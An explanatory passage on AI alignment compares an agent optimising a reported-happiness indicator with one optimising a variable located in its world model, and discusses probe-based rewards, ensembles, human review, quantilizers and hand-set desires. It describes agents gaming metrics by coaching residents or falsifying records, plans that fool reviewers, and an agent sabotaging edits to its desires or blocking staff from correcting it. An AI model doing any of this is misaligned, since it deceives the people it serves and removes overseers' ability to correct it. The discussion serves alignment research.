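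An alternative is to have the agent maximise an indicator, such as the number of residents who report being happy. Coaching the residents, pressing them for a positive answer or altering the records would also raise this number. If such tricks make up 1% of all plans, which is an invented but plausible figure, about 10,000 plans raise the number without making anyone happy, and only about 1% of the plans that raise it are good. The located variable's 9% would then be a big improvement, even though most of the plans it flags are still bad.

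| Source of error | Goal: reported happiness | Goal: the located variable |
|---|---|---|
| The agent falsifies the reports | Its score rises | It gains nothing, if its model separates reports from moods |
| The measured quantity differs from happiness | Coached residents count as happy | Residents in some unforeseen condition count as happy |
| The model mispredicts a plan's effects | The expected reports do not arrive | The expected happiness does not arrive, and the agent may not notice |

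The model-based goal removes errors that depend on falsifying the evidence. The mismatch between indicator and concept becomes a mismatch between a variable inside the model and the concept. Wrong forecasts affect both goals, but they are easier to notice with an indicator, because anyone can count the reports. People can also compare the reports with what families and nurses see. To check the located variable, they first have to understand what it responds to.

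The effect of improving the world model also depends on which variable the agent is optimising. An agent with an indicator goal gets better at everything that raises the indicator, including coaching. If the located variable is happiness, a better model brings the agent closer to what the designer wanted. If the variable is slightly wrong, a better model removes false forecasts but also helps the agent find and carry out plans that exploit the difference between that variable and happiness.

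### Internal features as training rewards

Some developers already use variables inside a model as a training target. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, did this to reduce the number of false claims that the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT makes in long answers. Checking such claims normally requires a stronger model with web search, which is expensive.

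Their system uses four probes. One marks each factual claim in an answer, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false. When that probability is high, the system prompts the model to keep, retract or correct the claim. The other two probes score the retractions and corrections, and the reward is these scores multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, supplied the labels for training the probes.

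After 360 steps of training, the whole system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims unprompted. Its retractions and corrections contributed 13, and inserting these into the answer as the model wrote it contributed 35 by making the rest of the answer more accurate. The original model with the same monitoring and insertions made about 31% fewer false claims, so the rewards account for only part of the improvement.

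The model made about 63 claims per answer both before and after training, so it did not reach this result by making fewer claims. Calculating the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using the stronger model.

Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could raise its reward only by changing the text it wrote, not its own activations. They found that it learned the intended behaviour, but they say further optimisation might change this. The evaluation used much the same grading procedure that had labelled the probes' training data, so it could miss errors that the grader and the probes shared. The researchers also audited examples by hand.

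Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, used a probe to train the small model Gemma-3-1B to write less toxic replies. The model wrote five replies to each hostile comment, and they trained it to prefer the one that the probe rated least toxic over the one it rated most toxic. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, or to 11% when an ordinary text classifier replaced the probe. Probes not used in the training could still detect toxicity well afterwards. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment only once and describe the results as noisy.

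Training against an internal detector can make that detector less reliable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found this effect with fixed detectors, but also found that training against detectors the researchers kept updating improved behaviour.

These experiments show that optimising an imperfect internal variable can improve the real outcome, at least when the optimisation is mild. Choosing between five replies is a much weaker search than choosing between a million plans. The targets were also easier to check than a resident's mood, because a stronger model can look up a factual claim and anyone can read a reply and judge whether it is toxic.

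### Several candidate variables

If the designer can't tell which of several variables is the right one, the agent could act only on plans that all of them flag and otherwise keep to the home's usual routine. Suppose a second variable also flags all 100 good plans and 0.1% of the others, and its mistakes are independent of the first's. Then only about one bad plan is flagged by both, and 99% of the remaining plans are good. But if the variables share half of their mistakes, about 500 bad plans remain, and only 17% of the remaining plans are good.

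Variables that come from the same labels are likely to share mistakes, because those labels may fit smiling as well as happiness. Using several models or probes helped only modestly in the experiments. On the wall task, penalising disagreement between five world models helped less than checking the actions. Wehner and Fritz found that ten probes reduced toxicity no further than one. The ten probes made toxicity easier to detect afterwards, but the researchers judged them largely unnecessary if a new probe can be trained after the optimisation.

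Caution also makes the agent reject good plans. If each of ten variables independently rules out 20% of the good plans, only about 11 in every 100 good plans will satisfy all ten. That is acceptable if one good plan is enough, but the agent will tend to reject unusual plans whether they are good or bad.

### Human labels on disputed cases

People could not review a million plans, but they could review some of the 1,100 that the variable flags. If they judged perfectly, they would need to look at about 11 on average to find a good one. If they approved every good plan but also 5% of the bad ones, about 50 bad plans would get through, and two-thirds of the approved plans would be good.

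The difficulty is deciding which cases to send them. Prasad and colleagues suggest using a more expensive check whenever a probe is uncertain. That would save money in ordinary use, but a search for high scores tends to find plans that the probe is confidently wrong about. Disagreement between differently trained variables is a better reason to ask, though it fails when they all make the same mistake.

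The agent may also find plans that look good to the reviewers but aren't, as in ARC's vault example, where a picture hides a theft. The designer can use the new labels to refit the variable, but the next search may find different errors.

### Limited optimisation

The agent could also search less hard. A "quantilizer" is an agent that picks at random from the top fraction of plans instead of taking the best one. In the example, the top 1% contains 10,000 plans, including all 1,100 that the variable flags, so a random pick is good 1% of the time.

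In exchange, the designer gets a limit on harm. An agent that picks at random from the top 1% of plans is at most 100 times as likely to choose any particular plan as one that picks at random from all of them. If one plan in a million would be a disaster, the agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it, whatever score the variable gives it.

| How the agent chooses | Chance of a good plan | Greatest possible chance of the disaster |
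|---|---|---|
| At random from all plans | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| At random from the top 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| At random from the flagged plans | 9% | 0.09% |
| The highest-scoring plan | Depends on the errors | 100% |

The limit holds whatever kind of error the variable has, so designers don't have to predict how it will fail. But the limit is useful only if random plans are fairly safe. If one random plan in 100 were disastrous, the top 1% could consist entirely of disasters. Designers could therefore have the agent choose among things that human carers actually do. The risk also grows with each choice, and an agent that made 1,000 such choices could have nearly a 10% chance of at least one disaster.

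Early stopping is a rough practical counterpart, but it has no such guarantee. It helped on the wall task and raised success from 64% to 68% on a robot arm task, but it made no difference on a third task. Tian and colleagues decided when to stop by carrying out plans on separate problems and seeing which worked. A designer who could test plans against residents' true happiness in this way would have little need for the located variable.

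### Attaching motivation to a learned concept

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, a learning process edits the agents' desires after unexpected rewards. Byrnes suggests that people with good enough tools for inspecting the world model could bypass this process by finding a concept directly and setting its desirability by hand. They could use this to make the agent value the continued, undisturbed editing of its own desires. Such an agent would let people go on correcting its goal, so a bad match for "happy" need not be permanent.

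Byrnes has serious doubts about building such agents at all, and calls the setup "just awful". He expects that an agent will, by default, sabotage the editing process to protect its existing desires. The process relies on rules of thumb, so it is hard to know whether it is working, and the desires it produces may be complicated and inconsistent. The same plan might seem attractive or unattractive depending on how the agent thinks about it. Byrnes discusses the design because he thinks it could produce powerful agents and is not sure that anyone will find a different one. He has no specific plan for giving people the control he would want them to have over an agent's motives.

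Setting a desire by hand doesn't remove the selection problem either. The agent still prefers whichever plan seems to fulfil the concept best, and "undisturbed editing" can have false positives too. An agent might keep the editing software running perfectly while making sure that the staff never use it to change anything.
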